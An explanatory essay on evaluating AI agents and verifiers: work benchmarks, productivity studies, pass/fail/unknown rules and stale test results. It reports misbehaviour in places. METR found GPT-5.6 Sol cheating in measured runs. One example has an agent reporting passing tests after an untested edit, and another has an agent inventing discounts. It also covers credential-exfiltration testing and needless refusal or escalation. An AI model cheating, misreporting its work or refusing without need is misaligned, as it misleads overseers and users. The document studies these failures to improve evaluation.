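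When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six. The worst, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded on about two. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the AI deliverables, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%. In one kind of failure, the agent delivered an 8-second video when the brief asked for 8 minutes. These results are for agents from a year ago and are not a sound basis for judging current ones.

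The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but almost all the deliverables failed, so high agreement was nearly guaranteed. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of the deliverables without looking at them would agree 94.2% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²). The 94.4% figure therefore doesn't show that the evaluators would agree on which work to accept. Mazeika and colleagues did recheck every AI deliverable that had been marked as a success, which guards against false passes. They expect agreement to fall as the agents' work becomes more complex.

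The evaluators also stand in for a real client, who could ask for changes and might care about things the brief left out. The benchmark excludes projects whose results take time to appear, such as search engine optimization, where the client pays for visitors who arrive weeks later. This makes grading practical, but it leaves out the work where a good deliverable is most likely to bring the client no benefit.

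### Blind comparison with an expert's work

Evaluators in the Remote Labor Index know which deliverable is the freelancer's. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tried to hide this in *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark of 1,320 tasks written by professionals in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and engineers. For a public set of 220 tasks, someone from the same occupation reads the request and ranks two or more unlabelled deliverables, one of them by a human expert. Graders could still recognize some models by their style, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

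In October 2025, graders rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. GPT-5 had a win rate of about 39%, but it completed only 1.7% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Those projects are longer and include more video and 3D design, and the two evaluations use different standards, so neither figure measures how much professional work GPT-5 could do in general.

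A deliverable can lose a comparison with a human's work and still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to re-examine GPT-5 deliverables that had lost. The experts rated about 29% as unfit for use, including about 3% that would have been harmful or dangerously wrong. In another 23% of the ratings, they disagreed with the first grader and preferred the model's work. In the remaining half or so, they found the work acceptable but weaker than the human's. A client who needed something usable by the evening might have been content with most of the losing deliverables.

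Expert grading is slow because each comparison takes more than an hour, and evaluating one model takes 1,980 comparisons, with three deliverables per task and three graders per deliverable. OpenAI therefore built an automated grader based on GPT-5. Patwardhan and colleagues score each judgment as 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if the grader prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two judgments is 1 minus the absolute difference between their scores. Agreement averaged 65.7% between the automated grader and experts, and 70.8% between experts.

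A grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50% on this measure, so the five-point gap is more significant than it looks. Measured from 50%, the automated grader gets about three quarters of the way to human agreement. It also couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, for example because it had no internet access. It agreed with experts less often on work by strong OpenAI models, and models often favor their own output, so it is a poor choice for deciding whether an OpenAI model beats a rival. A developer could still use it to compare versions of an agent cheaply before paying experts.

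Even good work costs the user time, because somebody has to check it. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the expected time for a professional who tries the model once and redoes the task if the result isn't good enough:

expected time = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

Here *M* is the model's working time, *R* the time for review, *w* the model's win rate and *H* the time the professional would need alone. On average, *H* was 404 minutes and *R* was 109. With GPT-5, which took about 4.5 minutes, the total is about 360 minutes, a saving of 11%. With the older GPT-4o, which won only 12.5% of its comparisons, the total is about 464 minutes, longer than the professional would need alone. The break-even point is a win rate of about 28%. The formula understates the time the model saves, because it assumes that the professional redoes work that is acceptable but weaker. On the other hand, it leaves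 out the harm from a catastrophic mistake that the review misses.

### Code that a company keeps

Both benchmarks stop once the work is graded. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

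Some of that increase might have happened without AI. To estimate AI's effect, He and colleagues use a method called difference-in-differences. They measure how each developer's output changed after the developer started using AI tools, and compare that with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. If an adopter's output rose by 50% while the coworkers' rose by 10%, the estimated effect would be a factor of 1.36 (1.5 / 1.1). The paper's main estimate for April 2026 is a factor of 1.46.

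The method assumes that without AI, the adopters' output would have changed in the same way as their colleagues'. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so this may not be quite true. The researchers also tried other statistical methods, which put the average effect of adoption between about 14% and 42%. They are more confident that AI raised output than they are about the size of the increase.

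It is harder to tell whether the extra code was any good. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, but it fell from 91% to 85%, so the share of pull requests that weren't merged rose from 9% to 15%. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly, but the total grew enough that the number of reverts per developer still rose by a factor of about 1.4. Customers notice how often the product breaks, and that can increase even when reverts make up a smaller share of pull requests.

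A merge also became weaker evidence during the study. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The company may be unusual, because *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that almost no pull requests were merged without review in the median project of its sample.

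He and colleagues looked for signs that developers were inflating the count, and found few. Pull requests got larger, and features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance. But they concede that these checks don't show the value of the added code.

### Software that people use

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked at later outcomes in releases and app stores. They combined the public GitHub activity of more than 100,000 developers with records of when each started using an AI tool. They matched every adopter with a developer who had been similarly active on the same date one year earlier. Comparing adopters with developers from the same year would be less reliable, because many of those developers may use AI without leaving a trace.

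Demirer and colleagues measure each developer's output relative to the 11 weeks before adoption. The table shows the increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, when the first burst of experimentation has passed. "Supervised agents" edit code while the developer watches, and "autonomous agents" work alone until they finish a task.

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | Total |
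|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | about 1,600% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | about 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | about 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | about 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured | about 30% |

The totals are sums of separate estimates. The autocomplete figures come from people who subscribed in 2022 and the agent figures from people who adopted agents in 2025, so the study didn't follow anyone through all three steps. The 180% increase in commits includes autonomous agents, but the 30% increase in releases doesn't, because these agents can't publish a release themselves. Without autonomous agents, the increase in commits is about 145%, still much larger than the increase in releases.

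The increase after adoption may not all be due to AI, since developers may try a new tool when they start a busy project. To check this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to Docker, a tool without AI that packages software. Commits by new Docker users were 23% higher after 21 to 30 weeks. Even if none of that increase was due to Docker, a similar bias would explain only a small part of the 109% increase for supervised agents.

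Other methods give very different figures. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) describes a study that searched the work of 160,000 developers for AI-written Python functions and attributed a rise of only 3.6% in quarterly code contributions to AI. This figure doesn't measure the change after one developer adopts a tool, but readers who have seen only one of the two numbers could get very different impressions.

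Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking effect by human bottlenecks. Somebody still has to review the code, combine it with other changes and decide what to release. In their model, suppose the output of one stage grows by a factor *A* while human effort at the next stage stays the same. The output of the next stage then grows by the factor

[*θA*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*)

where *θ* measures how strongly the next stage depends on the previous one, and *ρ* how easily more input can replace human effort. Their estimates imply that *ρ* is −3, so replacement is difficult. If *θ* is 0.5 (a value chosen for illustration), doubling the amount of code raises the output of the next stage by 21%, and an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%. So the same correct patch is worth more to a team with a free reviewer than to one whose reviewers already have a long queue.

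Demirer and colleagues looked at actual use in four marketplaces: the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps has risen in most of them since mid-2025. But the total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, hasn't risen in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps has hardly any users. The data can't show whether the apps are poor or people haven't found them yet.

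This part of the study has no comparison group, so it can't measure AI's effect on use. Total use didn't rise, but it might have fallen without AI. The analysis also leaves out software that companies write for themselves, such as a program that saves an accounting department ten hours a week but never appears in an app store.

### From a user outcome back to one run

These studies estimate what happens when hundreds or thousands of developers use a tool for months. Someone who has just paid for one run wants to know about that run, which can be more or less useful than they would expect from its quality.

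Suppose a bakery owner wants more orders and asks an agent to build an online ordering page. The agent builds it, the tests pass, a trial order arrives correctly and the page goes live. A professional comparing it with a freelancer's page would accept it. But after three months nobody has ordered online, because her customers are used to phoning the shop, so the page has passed every reasonable check without benefiting her.

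In another run, she asks the agent to compare the prices of four flour suppliers. An expert in a blind comparison would prefer a human analyst's spreadsheet, because the agent's has cramped columns and no summary. But the agent's prices are right, and she uses them to switch to a supplier that saves her $150 a month. The agent's spreadsheet resembles the GPT-5 deliverables that experts called acceptable but weaker.

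The bakery is an easy case because zero orders and a smaller flour bill are both obvious. Usually the effect is small compared with everything else that changes. Suppose the page had raised weekly sales by 1%, while sales normally vary by about 10% from week to week. If she compares average sales in the *n* weeks before the launch with the average in the *n* weeks after it, the standard error of the difference is 10% × √(2/*n*). To reduce that to 0.5%, she would need 800 weeks before and 800 weeks after, or more than 15 years of each. Her prices, her staff and probably her bread will have changed by then, and those changes could affect sales too.

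A business with many customers can get a better comparison by showing the new page to a random half of them. Both groups then experience the same holidays and weather, so these don't distort the result. But the test measures the effect of the finished page, which may include work that wasn't part of the agent's run. If her nephew corrected the opening hours and rewrote the menu before the launch, he deserves part of the credit.

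The number of complaints depends on both how often something fails and how many of the affected users report it. If one page fails for 40 customers and 5% complain, the owner gets two complaints. If another page fails for 10 customers and half complain, she gets five, so the page that failed for fewer customers looks worse. The same problem affects the reverts in He and colleagues' study, since nobody reverts a faulty change until someone notices the fault.

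### What an agent can fairly answer for

Given these difficulties, a developer might want to judge agents only on what they control. The agent that built the ordering page couldn't make anyone use it, so counting its run as a failure would punish good work. Judging by results also rewards luck. If the spreadsheet had contained a wrong price and the owner had happened to pick the cheapest supplier anyway, the run would have counted as a success. An agent trained to raise orders might also learn to do it in ways the owner would never approve, such as advertising discounts that don't exist.

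Testing models directly also gives an answer sooner than adoption rates or economic growth do. Patwardhan and colleagues call those measures lagging indicators of AI's effects, because new technologies can take years or decades to spread. An earlier answer is useful to anyone who has to decide this month whether to use an agent.

The owner could reply that she wanted the page to bring in orders. If the agent had access to her order book, it could have seen that all her orders came by phone and asked whether her customers would use a page. Asking was within its control. Benchmarks tend to omit this part of the job. GDPval puts the full context into each request, and when Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the requests to 42% of their length on average, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what was missing.

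The owner is right about the purpose, but that doesn't mean the number of orders should decide the verdict on the run. A fair judge would consider what the agent could have found out and done before it stopped, including by asking an obvious question. The judge would fail the agent for ignoring the order book, but not for a rainy summer or a new bakery across the street.

User outcomes are more useful for testing the acceptance checks than for judging individual runs. Suppose an agency has an agent build 200 ordering pages, all of which pass its checks, and 150 of them get no orders in three months. The agency can't tell from this which runs went wrong, but it now knows that its checks miss something its clients care about. It could ask each new client how customers order today, and advise some clients not to buy a page.

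## Financial answers and workflow gates: when to return pass, fail or unknown

A verifier usually has to give its verdict long before anyone knows the user outcome, and often before it has all the evidence. It can then fail the run, return unknown, or judge by the checks it completed. The best choice depends on what happens after the verdict and which mistake would do more damage.

Financial questions are a good test of such rules. US companies file their accounts in a format that programs can read, so a verifier can often prove that a number is wrong.

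### How FinVerify reaches a verdict

Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FinVerify*, describe a verifier for agents that answer questions about company accounts. A language model first extracts the numbers behind an answer, with their periods and units and a quote from the evidence for each. A program discards any quote that doesn't appear in the evidence or doesn't contain the number. Fixed rules then decide which of five groups of checks apply:

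- *Timing*: every cited document was public by the date the question sets, if it sets one.
- *Source*: the numbers appear in the evidence and agree with the filed accounts. This applies to every numerical answer.
- *Comparability*: the numbers have matching periods, units and companies, and the answer uses the requested unit.
- *Accounting*: the calculation gives the stated result and agrees with the company's own formulas.
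- *Definition*: the answer uses the right formula for the measure in question.

The groups come from a study of 190 wrong answers by agents. One agent, for example, compared Walmart's figure for fiscal 2025 with Tesla's for fiscal 2024. A language model sorted the errors, and no human checked the sorting. It put 145 under source and two under accounting, so repeating the agents' arithmetic would have caught few of them.

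The verdict follows from the results of the required checks:

1. If any check proves a violation, FinVerify rejects the answer.
2. If no check proves a violation but at least one can't reach a result, it abstains, which is its way of returning unknown.
3. It accepts the answer only if every required check passes.

Only a deterministic check against an authority, such as the filed accounts, can prove a violation. If a less reliable check reports a problem, such as a model that estimates whether a passage supports a claim, its result counts as unknown. If we rank the results as fail < unknown < pass, the verdict is the lowest result among the required checks:

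verdict = min(*r*₁, *r*₂, …, *r*ₙ)

One piece of missing evidence is enough to prevent a pass, but it can't cancel a violation that another check has proved.

### One claim, three verdicts

One question in the study asks for Texas Instruments' total current assets in fiscal 2025, in millions of dollars. The answer under test is 8,946, and FinVerify's model finds four numbers in the filing that add up to it: 3,225 in cash, 1,656 in short-term investments, 1,963 in receivables and 2,102 in prepaid expenses. The numbers are real and the addition is correct, so the source, timing and comparability checks all pass.

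The company's filing also lists the items that make up total current assets, including 4,804 of inventory. The correct total is 13,750. Guan and colleagues demonstrate this check with Z3, a program that tests whether a set of conditions can all be true at once. Z3 receives the five filed values, the formula, and the condition that the stated total matches the formula's result to within 0.01%. These cannot all be true, so FinVerify rejects the answer.

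The second and third rows of this table are invented variations on the case:

| Stated total | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 8,946 | The formula and all five filed values | Reject |
| 13,750 | The formula and all five filed values | Accept |
| 13,750 | The formula, but no readable value for inventory | Abstain |

In the third row the answer is right, but the program has to abstain because it can't compute the total to confirm it. It would have to abstain on 8,946 for the same reason.

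FinVerify is less strict when the company's formula is missing altogether. It treats the formula check as not applicable and tests only whether the calculation is internally consistent. The wrong total of 8,946 passed every other check, so FinVerify would probably have accepted it if the formula had been missing. Nine of the benchmark's 600 answers had no usable formula, and FinVerify accepted five of them. At most one of those five was wrong, because FinVerify accepted only one wrong answer in the whole benchmark. Still, a designer who wants missing evidence to prevent a pass has to distinguish a check that isn't needed from one that is needed but can't be run.

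### An older rule from telecommunications

ISO/IEC 9646, a 1990s international standard for testing whether a device follows its communication protocol, defines three verdicts. A test passes if the device's behavior gives evidence that it meets the requirement and nothing invalid occurs. A test fails if the behavior violates the requirement or the protocol. It is inconclusive if neither verdict is justified, for example because the device closes the connection, as the protocol allows, before the test reaches the message it was meant to examine.

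TTCN-3, a standardized language for writing such tests, adds "none" for a test that has no verdict yet and "error" for a fault in the test system. Test authors can set the other verdicts, but only the test system can set "error". During a test, a verdict can only get worse, in the order none, pass, inconclusive, fail, error. For pass, inconclusive and fail, this gives the same result as FinVerify's rule.

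In TTCN-3, an error also replaces a fail. This makes sense if the same faulty equipment produced both, because its observation of a failure is then suspect, but less sense if the evidence of failure came from another source.

### What the FinVerify experiments found

Guan and colleagues tested FinVerify on five sets of answers and compared it with a language-model judge that almost always accepts or rejects. In the table, precision is the share of accepted answers that were right, and accuracy is the share of accept and reject decisions that were right.

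| Benchmark | Answers (wrong) | Precision, FinVerify / judge | Accuracy, FinVerify / judge | FinVerify abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Finance Reasoning | 357 (190) | 76.7% / 56.4% | 70.3% / 62.9% | 18.8% |
| XBRLFiling | 600 (99) | 99.8% / 98.4% | 97.0% / 58.0% | 0.7% |
| FinanceBench-67 | 67 (22) | 87.9% / 69.7% | 80.0% / 52.2% | 25.4% |
| FinQA | 600 (117) | 89.0% / 85.2% | 81.6% / 37.7% | 13.8% |
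| TAT-QA | 600 (59) | 92.1% / 93.1% | 90.0% / 40.7% | 6.5% |

On Agent Finance Reasoning, FinVerify accepted 21 wrong answers, while the judge accepted 120. But it accepted only 69 of the 167 right answers, compared with the judge's 155. It rejected 65 of the others and abstained on 33. A bank would probably accept withholding a pass from 86 more right answers to avoid 99 false passes, because an analyst can recheck a right answer that was withheld, while a wrong one that passed may already have influenced an investment.

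FinVerify's rejections are less reliable than the word "proved" suggests. The rejected answer was correct in about a third of its rejections on Agent Finance Reasoning, 46 of 71 on FinQA and 13 of 17 on TAT-QA. A program that applies a rule correctly can still reach the wrong verdict if the language model gave it the wrong period or unit. Accepting every answer that contained a number would have been right 83.9% of the time on FinQA and 90.9% on TAT-QA, slightly more often than FinVerify was. Those two benchmarks supply only a short text and a table. On XBRLFiling, where FinVerify could consult the filed accounts, 94 of its 111 rejections were correct.

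The comparison also favors FinVerify because the judge couldn't see the filings on the three benchmarks where they contribute most to the gap in precision or accuracy. Guan and colleagues concede that a judge with the same evidence and tools would be a stronger test. They also didn't test FinVerify with individual groups of checks switched off, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the rule for combining results and how much from better evidence.

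### When the check itself may be broken

In some workflows, a verdict decides what the agent does next. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a workflow in which an agent attempts a task and an independent *gate*, usually a program, checks the result. If the gate passes the work, the workflow moves on. If the gate rejects it, the agent tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts. If the gate can't judge the work, the workflow stops, because the agent can't fix a broken check by retrying the task.

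When a gate can't read a file, the right response depends on whose file it is. The agent should fix a file it wrote, but the workflow should stop if the file contains the gate's own reference data. The error message may be the same in both cases, so before the run the workflow's author lists the files that the agent may not change. The gate may return "could not judge" only if one of those files is missing or unreadable or if somebody started the gate incorrectly, and never because a file from the agent is empty or damaged.

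Bhardwaj and colleagues wrote this rule after finding that 24 of their own checking programs, or gates, reported empty or damaged work as "could not judge". As a result, runs ended when the agent could still have corrected its file. The mistake also distorted a test of whether the gates would detect files damaged on purpose. The gates gave no verdict on 84 of the 233 damaged files, and the calculation left these out. Because the gates caught all of the other 149, the measured miss rate was zero, but the true rate could have been anywhere from 0 to 36%.

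Requiring an answer doesn't guarantee the right one. An empty file should normally fail, but a gate that checks only for invented legal citations will pass it because it contains none. Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 gates with this kind of fault in work they had already reviewed and released. The remedy is to check first that the required content exists. After they repaired the gates, none of 209 damaged files passed. But when they tried a new kind of damage without changing the gates again, 23.3% of the files passed.

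The two permitted causes are enough for a gate that finds everything it needs in local files. But if a gate has to check with a payment company whether a refund went through, and the company's server is down, neither cause applies. Rejecting the work would count the outage as the agent's failure and might make the agent send the refund again. The gate needs a third permitted cause for outside services that don't respond.

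Repeated attempts also give bad work more chances to pass. Suppose the agent never gets the task right, and each bad attempt independently has a 5% chance of a false pass. Over five attempts, the chance of at least one false pass is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

### Counting undecided requirements as unmet

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes Sauron, a verifier that judges each requirement as met or unmet, with no unknown verdict. One model searches the final state and the trajectory and proposes claims. A separate check compares each claim with its source, and only claims that pass can support a verdict. If Sauron runs out of its time and query budget before it can decide, it returns "unmet" with a marker that evidence is missing.

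This rule prevents an agent from earning credit for work that left no evidence. It also suits training, where every run needs a score. But an agent that did the work also loses credit whenever the record is incomplete. If the training program uses only "met" and "unmet" and ignores the marker, a run with a broken log gets the same score as a run with bad work.

The rule has the opposite effect when Sauron judges a statement that describes bad behavior, such as "the agent sent the report to an outsider", because "unmet" is then the good result. If Sauron can't decide, it defaults to "unmet" and clears the agent, although nobody has established that the report stayed inside the company. A cautious designer would choose the default separately for each requirement, or phrase every requirement so that "met" is the good result.

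Missing evidence hardly mattered in the published tests. Human annotators judged 2,586 requirements from 100 runs of a personal assistant, and Sauron, using GPT-5.6 Sol, reached a different verdict on 65 of them. In 48 of these cases it interpreted the requirement more strictly than the annotators did, and only three disagreements were about what the evidence showed. These runs took place in a simulated environment with detailed records, so a company whose tools log only half of what they do would probably have more undecided cases.

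Sauron detected unmet requirements with an F1 score of 0.96, compared with 0.92 for the best of the four other verifiers. The scoring counted every abstention as an error, so a verifier would have lost points for returning unknown even when it couldn't determine whether a requirement was met.

### Harm that one record can prove

*V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether coding agents cause harm while they work. In one kind of task, the testers plant fake credentials, and a program checks the receiving server's log to see whether the agent sent them there. If the credentials arrived, the run counts as compromised, even if the agent later refused to continue or completed the task. If the program can't collect the evidence and other evidence hasn't already established harm, the result stays unresolved and the agent gets no credit for safety.

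Proving safety takes more evidence than proving harm. One log entry can prove that credentials leaked, but proving that they didn't requires a complete log. If half the log is lost, the surviving half can still prove a leak, but it can't rule one out. For the same reason, an execution error doesn't erase harm that the evidence has already established, whereas in TTCN-3 an error verdict replaces a fail verdict.

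The rule prevents a crashed detector from making an agent look safe, but somebody has to investigate or repeat the cases it leaves unresolved. Repeating them can also bias the results. Feng and colleagues rerun attempts that exceed a time limit, so their results describe only attempts that finish in time. If an agent tended to run out of time on the attempts in which it would have done harm, it would look safer than it is.

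Sun and colleagues divide the undecided cases further. Their verifier rates an attempt "partial" if some requirements hold and it has no means of checking the others. It rates the attempt "unverified" if a check was possible but crashed or timed out. The distinction helps the verifier choose the best of several attempts, because it ranks "partial" above "unverified" and both above "refuted". Similarly, GitHub's separate states for pending and unknown outcomes, and Ant Group's four labels for undecided payment tests, are useful only if someone handles each state or label differently.

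### A failed lookup and a search that found nothing

Suppose a verifier searches the payment company's records for the $40 refund and doesn't find it. If the connection timed out, the failed search is no evidence about whether the refund was made. A completed search with no match is some evidence that it wasn't, but the strength of that evidence depends on how the search was done.

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026), a method for specifying and testing business agents, gives each lookup one of four statuses. A lookup is "resolved" if it returned a value, an "empty match" if it succeeded but found nothing, a "lookup error" if it failed, and "stale" if the information is too old. A system must not turn an error or an empty match into zero or "no" by default. Otherwise, an agent might conclude that a warehouse has no free space because the database timed out. Song illustrates the method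 with worked cases but reports no controlled experiment, so it is unclear how often the distinction prevents mistakes.

An empty match can be evidence of absence if the search would probably have found the record had it existed. Let *p* be the probability that the refund exists before the search, and *d* the probability that the search finds an existing refund. If the search never reports a refund that doesn't exist, the probability that the refund exists after an empty match is

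*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

Suppose experience with the agent puts *p* at 90%:

| Result of the lookup (invented figures) | Probability that the refund exists |
|---|---|
| Connection timed out | 90% |
| No match, from a search that finds 60% of existing refunds | 78% |
| No match, from a search that finds 99% of existing refunds | 8% |

The first row assumes that timeouts are equally likely with and without a refund. In the second row, the refund probably still exists, so a verifier that returned fail would usually be wrong. In the third row, the refund probably doesn't exist.

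A search with a high *d* must cover every place the record could be. The verifier needs the right order number and permission to see the account, and the records must be recent enough to include the refund. Song advises teams to find out in advance how each database represents a true zero, a missing row and a failed read, because these can look alike.

The search must also cover the whole source. Sanayei and colleagues require a program to go through every recorded call before Sauron can conclude that an agent never called a tool. An ordinary search without matches isn't enough, and neither is a shortened view. Suppose the requirement is that the shop made exactly one refund. Sauron's spreadsheet preview shows 15 rows by default, so a verifier that relied on it would miss a second refund in row 16 and give a false pass.

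### Reporting the undecided runs

Suppose an agent completes 100 runs, and the verifier returns 70 passes, 18 fails and 12 unknowns. If all the unknown runs failed, the success rate is 70%. If they all succeeded, it is 82%. With *P* passes, *F* fails and *U* unknowns, the range is

*P* / (*P* + *F* + *U*) ≤ success rate ≤ (*P* + *U*) / (*P* + *F* + *U*)

Dropping the unknowns and reporting 70 / 88, or 79.5%, is right only if the unknown runs succeeded about as often as the others, which would mean 9 or 10 successes among the 12. Unknown runs often differ from the rest, because whatever makes a run hard to check may also make it hard to complete.

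FinVerify's results on FinQA show the problem with real data. It accepted 446 answers, rejected 71 and abstained on 83. It therefore accepted 86.3% of the answers it decided. Across all 600, the rate would be 74.3% if every abstention were counted as a rejection and 88.2% if every one were counted as an acceptance. The share of all answers that were actually right was 80.5%. Only 48% of the undecided answers were right, compared with 86% of the decided ones. Answers with no number don't fully explain this gap. Even if FinVerify had abstained on all of them, only 68% of its other abstentions would have been on right answers.

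The range accounts only for missing verdicts, so wrong verdicts can put the true rate outside it. On Agent Finance Reasoning, FinVerify rejected so many right answers that its range, 25.2% to 44.0%, falls below the true rate of 46.8%. Anyone who publishes such a range should also have people check a sample of the passes and fails.

Song counts unknown verdicts as failures for safety rules but leaves them out of the calculation for quality rules, where the team reports their number separately. Counting them as failures is reasonable when a company is deciding whether to release an agent, because missing evidence shouldn't count in the agent's favor. It is less reasonable when comparing two agents, because the one with poorer logs will look less safe. A team that drops unknowns from a quality score should also publish the range of possible scores, since the number of unknowns alone doesn't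 show how far the score could be off.

### How abstaining can make a verifier look accurate

A verifier can raise its accuracy among decided cases by leaving hard cases undecided. If one verifier judges all 100 runs and gets 90 right, while another judges only the 20 easiest and gets them all right, the second has the higher accuracy, 100% against 90%. But people have to check the other 80 runs. *Coverage*, the share of cases that a verifier decides, is 100% for the first verifier and 20% for the second.

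FinVerify's 80% accuracy on FinanceBench-67 means that 40 of its 50 decisions were correct. Of all 67 answers, it judged 60% correctly and 15% wrongly, and left 25% for someone else to decide. Whether that is better than the judge's 52% right and 48% wrong depends on how much it costs to have a person review the remaining 17.

Comparing the two verifiers at the same coverage would be fairer. If a verifier attaches a confidence level to each verdict, a researcher can keep only the 75% of verdicts with the highest confidence, measure the error rate, and repeat this for other percentages. Guan and colleagues say that FinVerify still needs this analysis.

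The same problem arises with agents, which could meet every safety target by passing all their work to a human. Song therefore limits avoidable abstentions, in which an agent refuses or escalates even though it had the evidence and authority to act. A company could apply the same limit to its verifier by having people review a sample of the runs it marked unknown. If most of those runs had enough evidence for a pass or fail, the verifier is too cautious; otherwise, the company needs better records.

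### When disputed runs change the result

For one recent model, the treatment of a group of runs changed the published result by a factor of more than 20. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. In June 2026, it gave three figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it counted the runs in which the model had cheated:

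| Cheating runs | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Dropped | 71 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours |

The figures can differ so much because the time horizon depends on the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length, with three honest successes, three failures and four cheating runs. Its success rate is 30% if the cheating runs count as failures, 50% if the researchers drop them, and 70% if they count as successes. The tasks would then be longer than the model's time horizon, exactly at it, or shorter than it, respectively. METR regards none of its three figures as robust.

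METR knew that the model had cheated in these runs, so a verifier asked whether it did the task as intended should return fail, rather than unknown as it would for a run with a lost log. Someone deciding how long a task to give this model would do best to start from 11.3 hours. Whether the model could have completed those tasks honestly remains unknown. Dropping the runs means assuming that it would have succeeded about as often as it did in its honest attempts at similar tasks. But it may have cheated mainly on tasks it couldn't do, in which case 71 hours is too high even as an estimate of its ability.

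## Test results that expire when the files change

A verdict can be right when the verifier gives it and wrong five minutes later. Suppose an agent is adding discount codes to an online shop:

| Time (invented example) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent runs the shop's 212 tests. All pass, and the exit code is 0. |
| 10:04 | The agent edits the file that rounds prices to whole cents. |
| 10:05 | The agent reports that all tests pass. |

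The tool receipt correctly records that the tests passed at 10:00. But the shop will get the 10:04 version of the program, which nobody has tested. The receipt can't show whether the edit broke the rounding. The verdict on the 10:05 report should be "unknown" until somebody runs the tests again.

The simplest remedy is to run the tests after the agent has stopped, as SWE-bench does. This is less practical if the tests take hours, if several agents keep changing the same project, or if a new agent continues the work next week from the previous agent's notes. In those cases, somebody has to decide which earlier results still count.

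A tamper-proof record can still be out of date. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a protocol in which an agent's message to another agent carries evidence from a log that the sender can't write to. This evidence proves that something happened, but not that it still holds. In a test with 712 false messages, the receiver accepted only ten, all of which relied on outdated evidence. In five of them, a test suite had passed, then failed after the code changed, and the sender cited the earlier pass. In the other five, the sender had written a file twice and cited the first version.

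### Tying a result to the code it covers

*Assay* (Tiwari, Vass and Singh, 2026) describes a tool that treats a test result as valid only while the relevant code stays the same. Assay stores each result as a claim about one or more modules, which are usually folders of code. The claim records the command, its exit code, a hash of the full output, the number of tests that ran if Assay can read it from the output, and who made the claim. It also records a hash of the code, which in practice changes whenever the code does.

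A claim about the modules *s*₁, *s*₂, … is fresh if every recorded hash still matches:

*k*(*s*) when the command ran = *k*(*s*) now, for every *s* in the claim

By default, *k* covers the module's "cone", meaning the module and everything it depends on, directly or indirectly. If *h*(*m*) is the hash of a module's own files and it imports the modules *d*₁, *d*₂, …, then

*k*(*m*) = *H*(*h*(*m*), *k*(*d*₁), *k*(*d*₂), …)

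where *H* is the hash function. Modules that import one another share one hash.

Suppose the shop's program has three modules. "Checkout" imports "rounding", and "emails" has no connection to either. Their hashes are:

- *k*(rounding) = *H*(*h*(rounding))
- *k*(checkout) = *H*(*h*(checkout), *k*(rounding))
- *k*(emails) = *H*(*h*(emails))

The tests of all three modules passed at 10:00, so there are three fresh claims. The edit at 10:04 changes *h*(rounding), which changes *k*(rounding) and therefore *k*(checkout). Assay offers two other scopes. "Self" hashes only the module's own files, and "repo" hashes the whole project.

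| Claim | Cone | Self | Repo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of rounding pass | Stale | Stale | Stale |
| Tests of checkout pass | Stale | Fresh | Stale |
| Tests of emails pass | Fresh | Fresh | Stale |

The self scope is dangerously wrong in the second row, because a rounding error could make the checkout charge the wrong amount. The repo scope is safe, but it makes the agent repeat the email tests unnecessarily.

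If the agent undoes its edit exactly, the old hashes match again and the old claims become fresh without another test run. Assay keeps failed results on record, but they also expire when the agent changes the code, because they no longer describe the current version.

### What Assay's tests found

Tiwari and colleagues compared the scopes on five open-source projects. They assumed one claim per module, treated randomly chosen modules as edited, and counted the claims that lapsed. They repeated this 100 times for each number of edited modules. The table shows the results for four edited modules. The repo scope would have required rechecking every claim.

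| Project | Modules | Claims rechecked, cone | Claims rechecked, self | Needed rechecks that self missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Express | 35 | 16.6% | 11.4% | 27.8% |
| Flask | 16 | 66.7% | 25.0% | 45.7% |
| Gin | 7 | 81.9% | 57.1% | 29.3% |
| Axum | 90 | 66.3% | 4.4% | 67.6% |
| FastAPI | 195 | 7.9% | 2.1% | 22.7% |

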